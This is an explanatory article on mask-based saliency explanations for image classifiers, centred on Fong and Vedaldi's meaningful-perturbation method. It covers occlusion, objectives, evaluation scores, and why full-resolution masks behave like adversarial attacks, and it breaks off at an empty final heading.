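# Mask-based explanations of image classifiers, and how full-size masks exploit the classifier

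## How hiding parts of an image explains a prediction

A mask-based explanation of an image classifier is a map showing which parts of an image a prediction depends on. To make the map, a researcher hides parts of the image, runs the classifier again and records how the prediction changes. The mask is the array of numbers that sets how much of each pixel stays visible. These maps are a type of attribution map. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) define an attribution map as an array with the same dimensions as the input, apart from possible resizing, that can be laid over the input to explain the prediction.

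People want such maps because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe a well-known case in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs where only the wolves stood in snow. The classifier had good accuracy, but it labelled huskies on snow as wolves, and an attribution map located the evidence in the background rather than on the animal. Testing it on more photographs with the same bias would not have exposed the fault.

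### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixels to probabilities. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels, which amounts to 150,528 numbers once red, green and blue count separately. Eight layers of computation turn these into one raw score for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores S into probabilities that add up to 1:

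p(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

So the probability of "seal" can fall because the score for "seal" drops or because the score for another class rises. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw score rather than the probability to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other scores.

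Each entry in the gradient of a class score is the rate at which the score changes when one of the 150,528 input numbers changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all the entries. Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient directly into a map by taking the largest absolute entry among each pixel's three colour channels. The map shows which pixels would need to change least to move the score most.

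A gradient map shows how the classifier's output responds to small changes in each pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out that this is not quite the same as showing what the prediction rests on. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so the map is the same whether or not the object is in the picture. Deep networks are not linear and suffer less from this problem, but Fong and Vedaldi still found that the networks' gradient maps were diffuse, with strong responses in regions that held no obvious information. They therefore studied the effect of removing image regions instead of making arbitrary small changes to pixels.

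### Sliding a grey square

The simplest way to remove regions predates that argument. To find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. This could not have been guessed from the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer, which responded to lettering on the bodywork.

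The method, called occlusion, needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A region's importance for a class is the classifier's output for that class on the original image minus its output with the region covered. A negative value means that covering the region raises the output, perhaps because the region contains evidence for a competing class.

Occlusion takes a lot of computation. Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* that it needs one run of the classifier for every position of the square. A 64×64 square that moves in steps of 8 pixels and stays inside a 224×224 image has 441 positions. Measuring every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs.

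The map also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tested six sizes, from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels, and found that 35×35 gave a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. No one size is right for every image, because objects and their parts vary in size. A single square also misses evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph shows two seals and either one is enough for the label, covering only one changes the prediction little, so the map suggests that neither matters.

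### Masks and reference images

A mask removes both restrictions, since it can hide any shape and several places at once. It assigns every pixel a value m between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. The replacement comes from a second image, the reference image r. With x for the original image, the edited image e is

e = m·x + (1 − m)·r,

worked out pixel by pixel. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write the edit in this form, and the grey square is a special case of it: m is 0 inside the square and 1 outside, and r is grey everywhere.

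Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the image with the reference. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the same pixel in the reference has brightness 0.5. A mask value of 0 gives 0.5. A mask value of 0.9 gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, a change that a viewer would hardly notice. A mask can therefore alter an image everywhere without visibly hiding anything.

The reference image is meant to show that nothing is there, but no image does that perfectly. Fong and Vedaldi considered using a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal warn that every replacement can add evidence of its own. If a region is filled with plain green, for example, the classifier may treat it as grass, which raises the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

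### Deletion and preservation

Given an edit of this kind, one can ask for the best mask, and there are two natural ways to say what "best" means. Deletion looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Preservation looks for the smallest region that alone sustains it. Dabkowski and Gal call the results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. In the formulation of Fong and Vedaldi, with f(e) for the probability of the chosen class on the edited image,

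- deletion minimises λ·Σ(1 − m) + f(e);
- preservation minimises λ·Σm − f(e).

The sums run over the values of the mask. In deletion, the first term grows as the mask hides more of the image, and the second falls with the class probability. In preservation, the first term grows as the mask keeps more of the image, and the second falls as the probability rises. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Under deletion, hiding one more pixel completely adds λ to the first term, so it lowers the total only if the class probability falls by more than λ. Fong and Vedaldi search for the minimum by gradient descent, adjusting all the mask values together in small steps.

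Dabkowski and Gal searched for both regions in one photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region was very small and showed a single seal, with parts of its face and its whiskers. They thought even a human would have trouble recognising what remained, but the classifier still gave "seal" a probability above 90%. The smallest destroying region was much larger and removed nearly all the evidence for seals.

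Both answers are correct, because the photograph contains the evidence for "seal" several times over. One piece is enough to keep the label, but deletion has to hide all of them. The classifier may therefore have used the second seal even if a preservation mask leaves it out. Dabkowski and Gal ideally want a region that keeps the label when shown alone and removes it when hidden.

Either search can also pick out something other than the object, which is sometimes a useful finding in itself. In one image of chocolate sauce, Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask singled out a spoon instead of the expected jar of sauce. When they covered each separately by hand, covering the spoon lowered the probability more. They suggest this is because ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" photographs contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true of the images they looked through.

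### Scoring a map

A map that looks convincing may still be wrong about the classifier, so researchers score maps numerically. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores that need no human annotation. Both start by using the map to rank the pixels from most to least important.

To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels in that order, a fixed number at a time, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map should rank the decisive pixels early, so the probability should fall quickly and the area should be small. For the insertion score, one starts from an image stripped of detail and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should give a large area. The deletion score evaluates a finished map from any method, unlike deletion as a search, which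 produces a mask.

RISE makes its maps from thousands of random masks. The importance of a pixel is the average class probability over the masks that kept it visible. On ImageNet photographs and a standard classifier, ResNet50, these maps scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Maps made with a sliding 64×64 window scored worse on both, at 0.142 and 0.662.

The deletion and insertion scores depend on how one hides pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because a region restored onto a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and if that outline is oval, the classifier may predict a balloon. Both scores are computed on edited images, so they have the same problem as other methods that use reference images.

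An older test, the pointing game, compares the map with human annotation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the named object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, computed for each category and then averaged. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object to make the comparison fairer to methods with very coarse maps.

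The figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Always pointing at the centre of the image, without using a classifier, hits the object 69.5% of the time on the photographs of PASCAL VOC07 and 27.7% of the time on COCO, a harder collection in which many images contain several kinds of object. Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game on about 20,000 COCO images. Their masks scored 37.5%, above the centre baseline but below the 44.5% of simple occlusion. They had not expected the masks to excel, because deletion is meant to find the smallest region that matters and to find spurious correlations. A mask that marks a spoon, for example, counts as a miss when the label is "chocolate sauce". Petsiuk and colleagues criticise scoring by location in general for the same reason. If a classifier labels a photograph "car" because of the road, a map that correctly marks the road loses points.

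### Adversarial examples and the number of free values

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, and made the network AlexNet label a variety of photographs "ostrich" although the altered copies looked the same as the originals. The changes work because of their pattern more than their strength. On handwritten digits, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simpler method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed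 the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by moving every input number one tiny step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The step was no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a more recent paper on the same phenomenon in the same broad family of networks.

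Searching for a mask also optimises an image against a classifier. How fine a pattern the search can produce depends on the number of free values in the mask, meaning values that can be set independently. A coarse mask has fewer free values than the image has pixels, and software enlarges it to the image's size before use. A full-size mask has one free value for every pixel, or one for every colour channel of every pixel. For a 224×224 image, the counts are as follows.

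| Mask | Free values | Pixels per free value |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 49 | 1,024 |
| 28×28 | 784 | 64 |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 1 |
| 224×224, colour channels separate | 150,528 | 1/3 |

Petsiuk and colleagues draw their random masks at 7×7, and Fong and Vedaldi optimise theirs at 28×28 for GoogLeNet and enlarge them eightfold. One reason for the 7×7 grid is that it limits the number of possible masks. With 49 on-off values there are 2⁴⁹, still far too many to try, but with one value per pixel there are 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶, and a random sample would need to be larger to give a good estimate. Petsiuk and colleagues also cite the danger of adversarial effects when each pixel has its own mask value.

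With a full-size mask, the search can find a faint pattern that changes the prediction but leaves the object in plain view. Dabkowski and Gal showed this with a photograph that lost its confident label of "tabby cat" under a mask whose effect on the image was almost invisible. Such a mask meets the goal of deletion, since it hides very little and destroys the prediction, but it doesn't reliably show which parts of the photograph the original prediction depended on.

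## Finding a mask by gradient descent

Fong and Vedaldi called their method meaningful perturbation. A perturbation is any change to the classifier's input, and they wanted changes with a plain meaning, such as "this region is gone". The gradient of a class score lacks such a meaning. For example, suppose a linear classifier gives each pixel of a two-pixel image a weight of 3. One image has brightness 0.9 in the left pixel and 0 in the right, and another has the reverse. The gradient is (3, 3) for both images, although only one pixel adds anything to the score in each.

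The gradient includes the effect of brightening a dark pixel, which does not remove evidence. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a mask that fades pixels towards black, and calculated the rate of change of the classifier's output with respect to the mask values, starting from a mask of all ones. The result is the gradient multiplied by the image, pixel by pixel. In the example this gives (2.7, 0) for one photograph and (0, 2.7) for the other, so the map now depends on the image.

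For a deep network, even this product describes only the start of the fade, because the classifier's response to dimming a dog's face by 1% may not predict its response to removing the face. The method therefore changes the mask in many steps and computes a new gradient at each one.

Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs, so one can measure its accuracy. "Rotating the photograph does not change the label" is such a rule. A version that holds for rotations up to 30 degrees is more informative than one that holds up to 10, because it implies the narrower rule. Similarly, they look for small deletion masks to summarise the effect of deleting regions as compactly as possible.

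### From deletion to the published objective

When Fong and Vedaldi minimised the plain deletion objective, area cost plus class probability, they got masks that changed the prediction with fine patterns instead of hiding the object. Their final objective adds a cost on roughness, shifts the image at random and builds the mask from a coarse grid:

λ₁·Σ(1 − m) + λ₂·Σ|∇m|^β + average over τ of f(e(x shifted by τ, M)).

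Here m is a 28×28 mask and M is the same mask enlarged to 224×224. ∇m stands for the differences between neighbouring values of m, and τ is a small random shift of the image.

The area term, λ₁·Σ(1 − m), is the same as in the plain objective. With the published λ₁ of 0.0001, deleting one grid cell, which covers 64 pixels, adds 0.0001 to the term. Deleting all 784 cells adds 0.078.

The roughness term is the total variation (TV) penalty, which raises each difference between neighbouring mask values to the power β, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by λ₂. The published values are λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. A single deleted cell surrounded by kept ones differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so its TV penalty is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. That is 400 times its area penalty, and the search will delete a lone cell only if the class probability falls by more than about 0.04.

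Because the roughness penalty cubes the difference between neighbouring cells, it is much smaller for a gradual edge than for a sharp one. For a deleted block of 10×10 cells with a sharp edge, the area penalty is 0.01 and the roughness penalty from the 40 edge differences is 0.40. If the mask instead rises from 0 to 1 in four steps of 0.25 around the block, the area penalty increases to about 0.017 but the roughness penalty falls to about 0.03. This is partly why the published masks are smooth blobs.

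The random shift, or jitter, moves the image by 0 to 3 pixels while the mask stays in place. A mask pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels then loses its effect, while a mask that covers a dog's face still covers nearly all of it, even after a shift of 3 pixels. The objective averages over all shifts, and the search approximates this average by drawing a new shift at every step.

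Enlarging the mask restricts it further. Each of the 784 values spreads over an area of the image eight pixels wide, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels then smooths the boundaries between these areas, so M can't alternate from one pixel to the next, whatever the values are.

### What the mask does to the image

When the replacement is a constant colour or random noise, Fong and Vedaldi use the usual mixture of image and reference. When it is blur, the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel. The standard deviation of the blur at pixel u is

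σ(u) = σ₀·(1 − M(u)), with σ₀ = 10 pixels.

A mask value of 1 leaves the pixel sharp, 0.5 blurs it with a standard deviation of 5, and 0 blurs it with the full 10. The 2017 paper instead uses σ₀·m(u) as the standard deviation, which would blur the kept pixels and leave the deleted ones sharp, contrary to its own formulas for colour and noise. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods that remove features, repeats that form. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the consistent form, which blurs the deleted pixels.

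Blur was the default replacement. Colour and noise can create sharp contrasts more easily than blur, and Fong and Vedaldi found that these two replacements were especially prone to producing false patterns.

### One run

Suppose GoogLeNet labels a photograph "flute" and we want to find the region that label depends on. Fong and Vedaldi start the search with a blurred circle in the centre of the image. They try radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 and pick the smallest circle that causes at least 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. If no circle does, they start with everything blurred. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, they report that the circle worked better than random values or constant masks of 0, 0.5 and 1. They soften its edge, in case a sharp disc triggers false patterns, and shrink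 the mask to 28×28.

Each step then enlarges the mask, shifts the photograph, blurs it according to the mask and runs GoogLeNet on the result. It adds the area and roughness penalties to the probability of "flute", and a backward pass computes how this sum would change with each of the 784 mask values. Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts each value's step size to its recent gradients, updates the mask. Any value below 0 or above 1 is then set to the nearer limit. The search stops after 300 steps.

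In the published example, the probability of "flute" fell from 0.9973 on the original photograph to 0.0007 on the edited one. Anyone can check this result by applying the mask and rerunning the classifier.

Fong and Vedaldi used a second group of settings when they wanted the mask to cover more of an object.

| Setting | Default | For locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability to lower | The target class | The five most probable classes together |
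| Area weight λ₁ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Roughness weight λ₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exponent β | 3 | 2 |
| Mask grid | 28×28 | 28×28 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps | 300 | 300 |

The search takes 300 steps, while LIME needs 5,000 randomly masked copies of the image by Fong and Vedaldi's count. LIME runs the classifier on these copies and fits a simple model to its outputs. But each of the 300 steps also needs a backward pass, so this search, unlike occlusion, requires the classifier's gradients.

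The same method can search for a preservation mask if the signs of the class and area terms are changed. Fong and Vedaldi thought the deletion masks looked better. They argued that a mask can always delete some evidence for the class from a photograph, but if the classifier was unsure to begin with, a mask may be unable to raise the probability without creating false evidence.

### Tests of the masks

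If a mask works only because of its exact values, a rough copy of it should fail. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred each finished mask further, then made it binary by deleting every pixel whose mask value was below a threshold. They raised the threshold from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and applied the resulting masks with all three replacements, although the search had used only blur.

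They rescaled the resulting probabilities as (p − p_b)/(p₀ − p_b), where p is the probability on the edited image, p₀ on the original and p_b on a fully blurred copy. The value is 1 when the edit has no effect and 0 when it lowers the probability as much as blurring the whole image does. (The numerator in the paper is p − p₀, which would run from 0 to −1, but the plotted curves run from 1 down towards 0.) The average fell quickly as the threshold rose, for colour and noise as well as blur. This is good evidence that the masks don't depend on fine detail or on one type of replacement, but weaker evidence that they mark the best region. A higher threshold also deletes more of the image, and the published curves include no comparison with masks of the same size placed elsewhere.

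Fong and Vedaldi also compared the size of the regions that different methods pick out. For each map, they kept the pixels above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them and blurred the inside of the box. They varied the threshold and recorded the smallest box that suppressed the class by 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% on the common scale. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels, ahead of occlusion, Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and three other methods. The comparison somewhat favours their masks because the search that produced them used the same kind of blur to lower the same probability, while the other six maps were not made this way.

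Boxes also helped to check individual explanations. In the photograph of chocolate sauce where the mask had marked a spoon, covering the jar of sauce lowered the probability from 0.610 to 0.351, while covering the spoon lowered it to 0.015. In a photograph of a pickup truck, the mask differed from the map produced by contrastive excitation backprop, which sends a signal for the class backwards through the network and subtracts a contrasting signal. The contrastive map highlighted the rear bumper, but covering that area raised the probability of "pickup" from 0.717 to 0.850. Covering a box based on the mask lowered it to 0.018.

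Fong and Vedaldi noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more to the classifier than their feet, and they used the masks to test this. They took 3,558 ImageNet photographs from 76 animal classes, with annotations marking the visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask in a 5×5 window around each mark. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet, meaning the search had deleted the eyes more thoroughly.

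The size of the gap varied: the average at the feet was 3.82 times the average at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. By group, the ratio ranged from 4.03 for small mammals to 1.96 for amphibians and reptiles. The average was higher at the feet in all 76 classes, which is unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap might still come from the starting circle, if eyes tend to be nearer the centre of the photographs than feet are.

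Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to detect adversarial examples. They altered photographs with a standard attack and computed masks for the classifier's top label on both the clean and altered copies. The masks for the altered copies looked abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi then trained an AlexNet on 4,000 masks to tell the two kinds apart, and it correctly classified 93.6% of another 1,000. Networks trained on maps from other methods did much worse.

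Fong and Vedaldi also applied each mask to the altered photograph it came from, to delete the evidence for the false label. The label from the clean photograph became the most probable again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases, and it was among the top five in every case. These results are for one attack, which was not designed to produce normal-looking masks.

### Locating and pointing at objects

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks could locate objects by drawing a box around the strongest part of each map for about 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They counted a box as wrong if the area it shared with the annotated box was less than half the total area the two boxes covered. They chose the strongest part in three ways: pixels above a fixed value, the pixels that hold a given share of the map's total, and pixels above a multiple of its mean. The table gives the percentage of wrong boxes,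 so lower is better. Excitation backprop is the version of the pickup-truck method without the subtraction.

| Map | Fixed value | Share of total | Multiple of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, settings for locating objects | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Mask, default settings | 48.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
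| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

The masks ranked first under the fixed-value rule. When each method used the rule that suited it best, they ranked below both excitation backprop and the plain gradient, which they were meant to improve on. They beat Grad-CAM and occlusion under all three rules, but only with the settings chosen for the task.

The masks did worse in the pointing game. They scored 37.49% on COCO, barely above the gradient's 36.40% and far below the 50.95% of contrastive excitation backprop, the best method. One reason is that deletion isn't meant to locate objects. Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that the masks failed to mark very small objects, which they attributed to the area and roughness penalties.

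Fong and Vedaldi then checked whether the idea or the implementation was to blame. Sliding a soft-edged, blurred circle over the image scored 45.41%, slightly better than the usual grey square at 44.50%. They also covered the image with blurred circles of random size and position, kept the 10% that suppressed the class most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest of these. That scored 42.31%. Both variants use blur, and the second picks a small region with a large effect, so they concluded that the principles were sound even though their implementation performed poorly. The results support that conclusion for blur and small regions, but they also show that a search over 784 values did worse at this task than trying circles.

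### Weighing area, smoothness and class probability

Two years later, Fong and colleagues criticised the objective for adding up a class response, an area and a measure of roughness, which are "not commensurate". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how these terms trade off against each other, but there is no natural rate of exchange between them. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

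The 10×10 block with the sloping edge shows how much the best mask can depend on the weight λ₁. At the default λ₁ of 0.0001, the block's area and roughness penalties total about 0.05. Blurring the whole image has an area penalty of 0.078 and no roughness penalty, because a uniform mask has no differences between neighbours. Blurring everything is therefore the better solution if it lowers the class probability by just 0.03 more than the block does. With λ₁ at 0.001 and the other settings unchanged, the total penalty is about 0.21 for the block and 0.78 for the whole image, so blurring everything would have to lower the probability by 0.58 more than the block does. For the same classifier and photograph, the evidence therefore appears to be in the block at the larger weight but may appear to be everywhere at the default.

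Fong and Vedaldi's own settings support this criticism. When they placed masks on the inner layers of the network VGG-16 instead of on the image, they used λ₁ = 0.00005 for a 112×112 mask and 0.01 for a 7×7 mask, and reduced λ₂ by a factor of ten for the smallest masks. They note that smaller masks need a stronger area penalty and a weaker roughness penalty. Changing the settings for locating objects cut the error rate by about 3 to 4 percentage points, but the target classes, λ₁ and β all changed together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the weights.

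Such a change affected the maps for fifty photographs of sunglasses, only 8% of which GoogLeNet labelled correctly. With the default settings, the masks mostly marked the glasses, which Fong and Vedaldi took as a sign that the network had a reasonable idea of the object. With the settings for locating objects, the masks showed what had distracted it. The first set of maps concerns the label "sunglasses", while the second concerns the network's five highest-scoring labels. When only the weights differ, both sets concern the same labels, so the choice of labels can't explain a difference between the maps.

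An edit that lowers "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007 does so whatever weights led to it, so the objection doesn't make an individual mask false. But the choice of weights does undermine the claim that the mask marks the smallest region that matters, and any comparison of mask sizes between photographs or classifiers. The defaults are still useful outside the network they were tuned for. Fong and Vedaldi applied them to AlexNet and VGG-16 as well as GoogLeNet, and found that the masks for all three networks generally marked the same or similar parts, though those for GoogLeNet looked slightly better.

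The maps also depend on other settings. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how much the maps change with the number of steps, the blur strength and the random seed. They argue that the starting circle strongly biases the search towards one kind of explanation. Many users start from random values instead, but then the map changes with the seed.

Stronger blur made the maps noisier and more scattered for an ordinary ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for one trained to withstand small adversarial changes. The search on the adversarially trained network also settled within about 10 steps, whereas the ordinary network's maps varied greatly with the stopping point. Some of that variation is unsurprising, since Bansal and colleagues compared the default 300 steps with runs as short as 10. But they also found that the stopping point could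 change the result of a comparison between the two classifiers.

Fong and colleagues dealt with the weighing problem by fixing the mask's area in advance. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead used a variant called MP2, which drops the area penalty, the roughness penalty and the jitter. Rather than running for a fixed 300 steps, MP2 stops when the class probability reaches chance. It keeps the 28×28 grid and the blur radius of 10, so its maps still depend on the choice of blur.

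## Why a full-size mask can change the prediction without hiding the object

Fong and Vedaldi's plain deletion objective produced fine patterns instead of masks that hide the object, because it can be rearranged into the objective of an adversarial attack.

### The mask search as an attack

An attacker wants a small change δ to the image x that lowers the probability f of the current class. One way to find it is to minimise

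c·size(δ) + f(x + δ),

where c sets the cost of a larger change. With no other constraint, this search easily finds a change that people can't see, as *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out.

A mask search edits the image to m·x + (1 − m)·r, which equals x + (1 − m)·(r − x). So a mask also adds a change to the image, and that change is δ = (1 − m)·(r − x). At any pixel i that differs from its reference, the deleted amount 1 − m equals |δ| divided by |r − x|. Substituting this into the deletion objective gives

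λ·Σ |δ_i| / |r_i − x_i| + f(x + δ).

Optimising a full-size mask is an adversarial attack in which each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of its distance from the reference. The only other differences from an ordinary attack are that a pixel can move only towards its reference and that, if its three colour channels share one mask value, they must all move by the same fraction.

The area term is poor at preventing invisible patterns because it gives the same penalty for deleting 1,000 pixels by 5% as for deleting 50 pixels completely. The first edit may be impossible to see, while the second leaves a small hole.

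Fong and Vedaldi describe the search for adversarial examples as complementary to their own. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, conclude from the similarity that any method of this kind has to guard against false evidence, since an unguarded search can create evidence for a class that is absent from the photograph. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, instead studied deliberate tampering, where someone alters an input to make its explanation misleading.

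### The gain from one mask value

The gradient shows which pixels the search will choose first. Pixel i of the edited image is m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·r_i, so lowering m_i by a small amount moves the pixel by that amount times r_i − x_i. Starting from a mask of all ones, the class score therefore falls at the rate

g_i = (∂f/∂x_i)·(x_i − r_i)

per unit of mask value. The first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel, and the second is the pixel's distance from the reference, with its sign. We can call g_i the gain from deleting the pixel. With a black reference, r_i is 0 and the gain is the gradient multiplied by the image, as before. If the colour channels share a mask value, their gains add up. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, derive the same product for a method that optimises a whole sequence of masks.

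Deleting a pixel improves the objective when it reduces the class probability by more than λ, the area penalty per pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8, its reference has brightness 0.5 and the gradient there is 0.002. The estimated reduction is 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006, six times the default λ of 0.0001. To first order, deleting a thousand such pixels, or 2% of a 224×224 image, lowers the class probability by 0.6 and adds only 0.1 to the area penalty. The formula doesn't require these pixels to touch each other or to lie on the object.

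A mask has less freedom than an ordinary attack. It can't brighten a pixel that is already brighter than its reference, push a pixel past its reference, or change one that already matches it. Only pixels with a positive gain are useful. If the sign of the gradient is unrelated to whether the pixel is brighter or darker than its reference, about half of the pixels, or 25,000, are useful.

A mask can still change the prediction when it can move only half of the pixels in a harmful direction. Suppose the score is linear and an attack moves every pixel by the same small step in its most harmful direction. A mask that takes the same step, but only for the half of the pixels whose harmful direction is toward their reference, has about half the effect, and doubling the step makes up the difference. For a pixel at a distance of 0.3 from its reference, a step twice as large as the one Goodfellow and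 colleagues used on GoogLeNet corresponds to a mask value of about 0.974.

The optimiser can even begin with a step much like theirs, because Adam's first update moves each value by roughly the learning rate, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. If a full-size mask starts at all ones, with the published learning rate of 0.1 and only the area penalty, this update moves every pixel whose gain exceeds its area penalty about a tenth of the way to its reference.

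### A worked example

This example illustrates the effect of resolution with a linear score and invented numbers. An image has 224×224 = 50,176 pixels, of which 4,096 belong to a 64×64 object. Each pixel's gain is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of 0.5σ on the object and 0 elsewhere, so only the object contains real evidence. The search deletes a pixel when its gain exceeds a penalty of 0.4σ.

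Of the 46,080 pixels outside the object, by chance 34% have an effect larger than the penalty for deleting a pixel, so the search deletes about 15,900 of them. On the object, 54% of the pixels exceed the penalty, so the search deletes about 2,200 more. A full-size mask therefore deletes about 18,100 pixels, 88% of them outside the object, and keeps nearly half of the object.

Suppose the mask instead has one value for each block of 8×8 pixels, and the blocks line up with the object. The search compares the average gain in a block with the same penalty. Averaging 64 independent draws leaves the mean unchanged but divides the standard deviation by 8, to 0.125σ. A block outside the object now exceeds the penalty only if its average gain is more than 3.2 standard deviations above its mean. On average, this happens for about 0.5 of the 720 blocks outside the object, while about 50 of the 64 blocks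 on the object exceed the penalty. About 99% of the deleted blocks therefore lie inside the object, because averaging within a block reduces the noise but preserves the real evidence.

The table adds two sizes in between, and the total drop in the score for each mask.

| Mask | Deleted | Share outside the object | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per pixel | 18,100 pixels | 88% | 19,700σ |
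| 2×2 blocks | 3,030 blocks | 80% | 8,660σ |
| 4×4 blocks | 326 blocks | 48% | 3,000σ |
| 8×8 blocks | 51 blocks | 1% | 1,780σ |

Deleting exactly the object would lower the score by 2,048σ on average, while the full-size mask lowers it nearly ten times as much. The misleading mask is therefore the correct solution to the search problem as posed, and a better optimiser would only find it more reliably.

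Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. At a penalty of 3σ, the full-size mask shrinks to about 88 pixels, but 71% of them are still outside the object. There are over eleven times as many pixels outside the object as inside, so there are far more chances for an extreme value there.

### How real classifiers differ from the example

The mask size in the example is wrong for a real classifier, because a probability can't fall below zero. Once the label's probability is close to zero, deleting more pixels can barely lower it, and this may happen long before the search has deleted 18,100 pixels. If the search starts with the pixels that lower the probability most, the result may look more like the 88-pixel mask from the higher penalty. Such a mask looks neat and selective even though most of it is noise.

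Real gains are also not independent. A convolutional network applies each filter to small, overlapping patches of pixels, so neighbouring gains may rise and fall together. Some of this structure comes from the network's design. Wagner and colleagues found a grid-like pattern in their full-size masks for ResNet50, and it also appeared faintly outside the object.

Correlated noise averages out more slowly than independent noise. If the gains in the example were identical within every 2×2 patch, an 8×8 block would contain only 16 independent values, and the share of deleted blocks outside the object would be 48% instead of 1%. Coarse masks are therefore less safe than they appear from the table, and the block size needed depends on how far the correlations extend.

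Evidence for a class is spread unevenly over an object and can also lie outside it. A dog's face may contain most of the evidence for "pomeranian", and a spoon may contain evidence for "chocolate sauce". Some deletions outside the object are therefore correct, which makes it hard to recognise an artefact by its position alone.

The gain formula also treats each pixel separately. Hiding a whole face may lower the probability by much more than the sum of its pixels' gains, because the network combines eyes, nose and outline in later layers. The search recalculates the gains at every step and can find such combined effects. But with a full-size mask, it may change the prediction by altering scattered pixels before it finds them.

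The noise in the example is random, but a real classifier's gradient on a given photograph is fixed. Running the same search twice from the same starting mask can therefore produce the same artefact twice, so getting the same mask again is weak evidence that it marks something meaningful.

### Swirls, marks in the sky and an invisible mask

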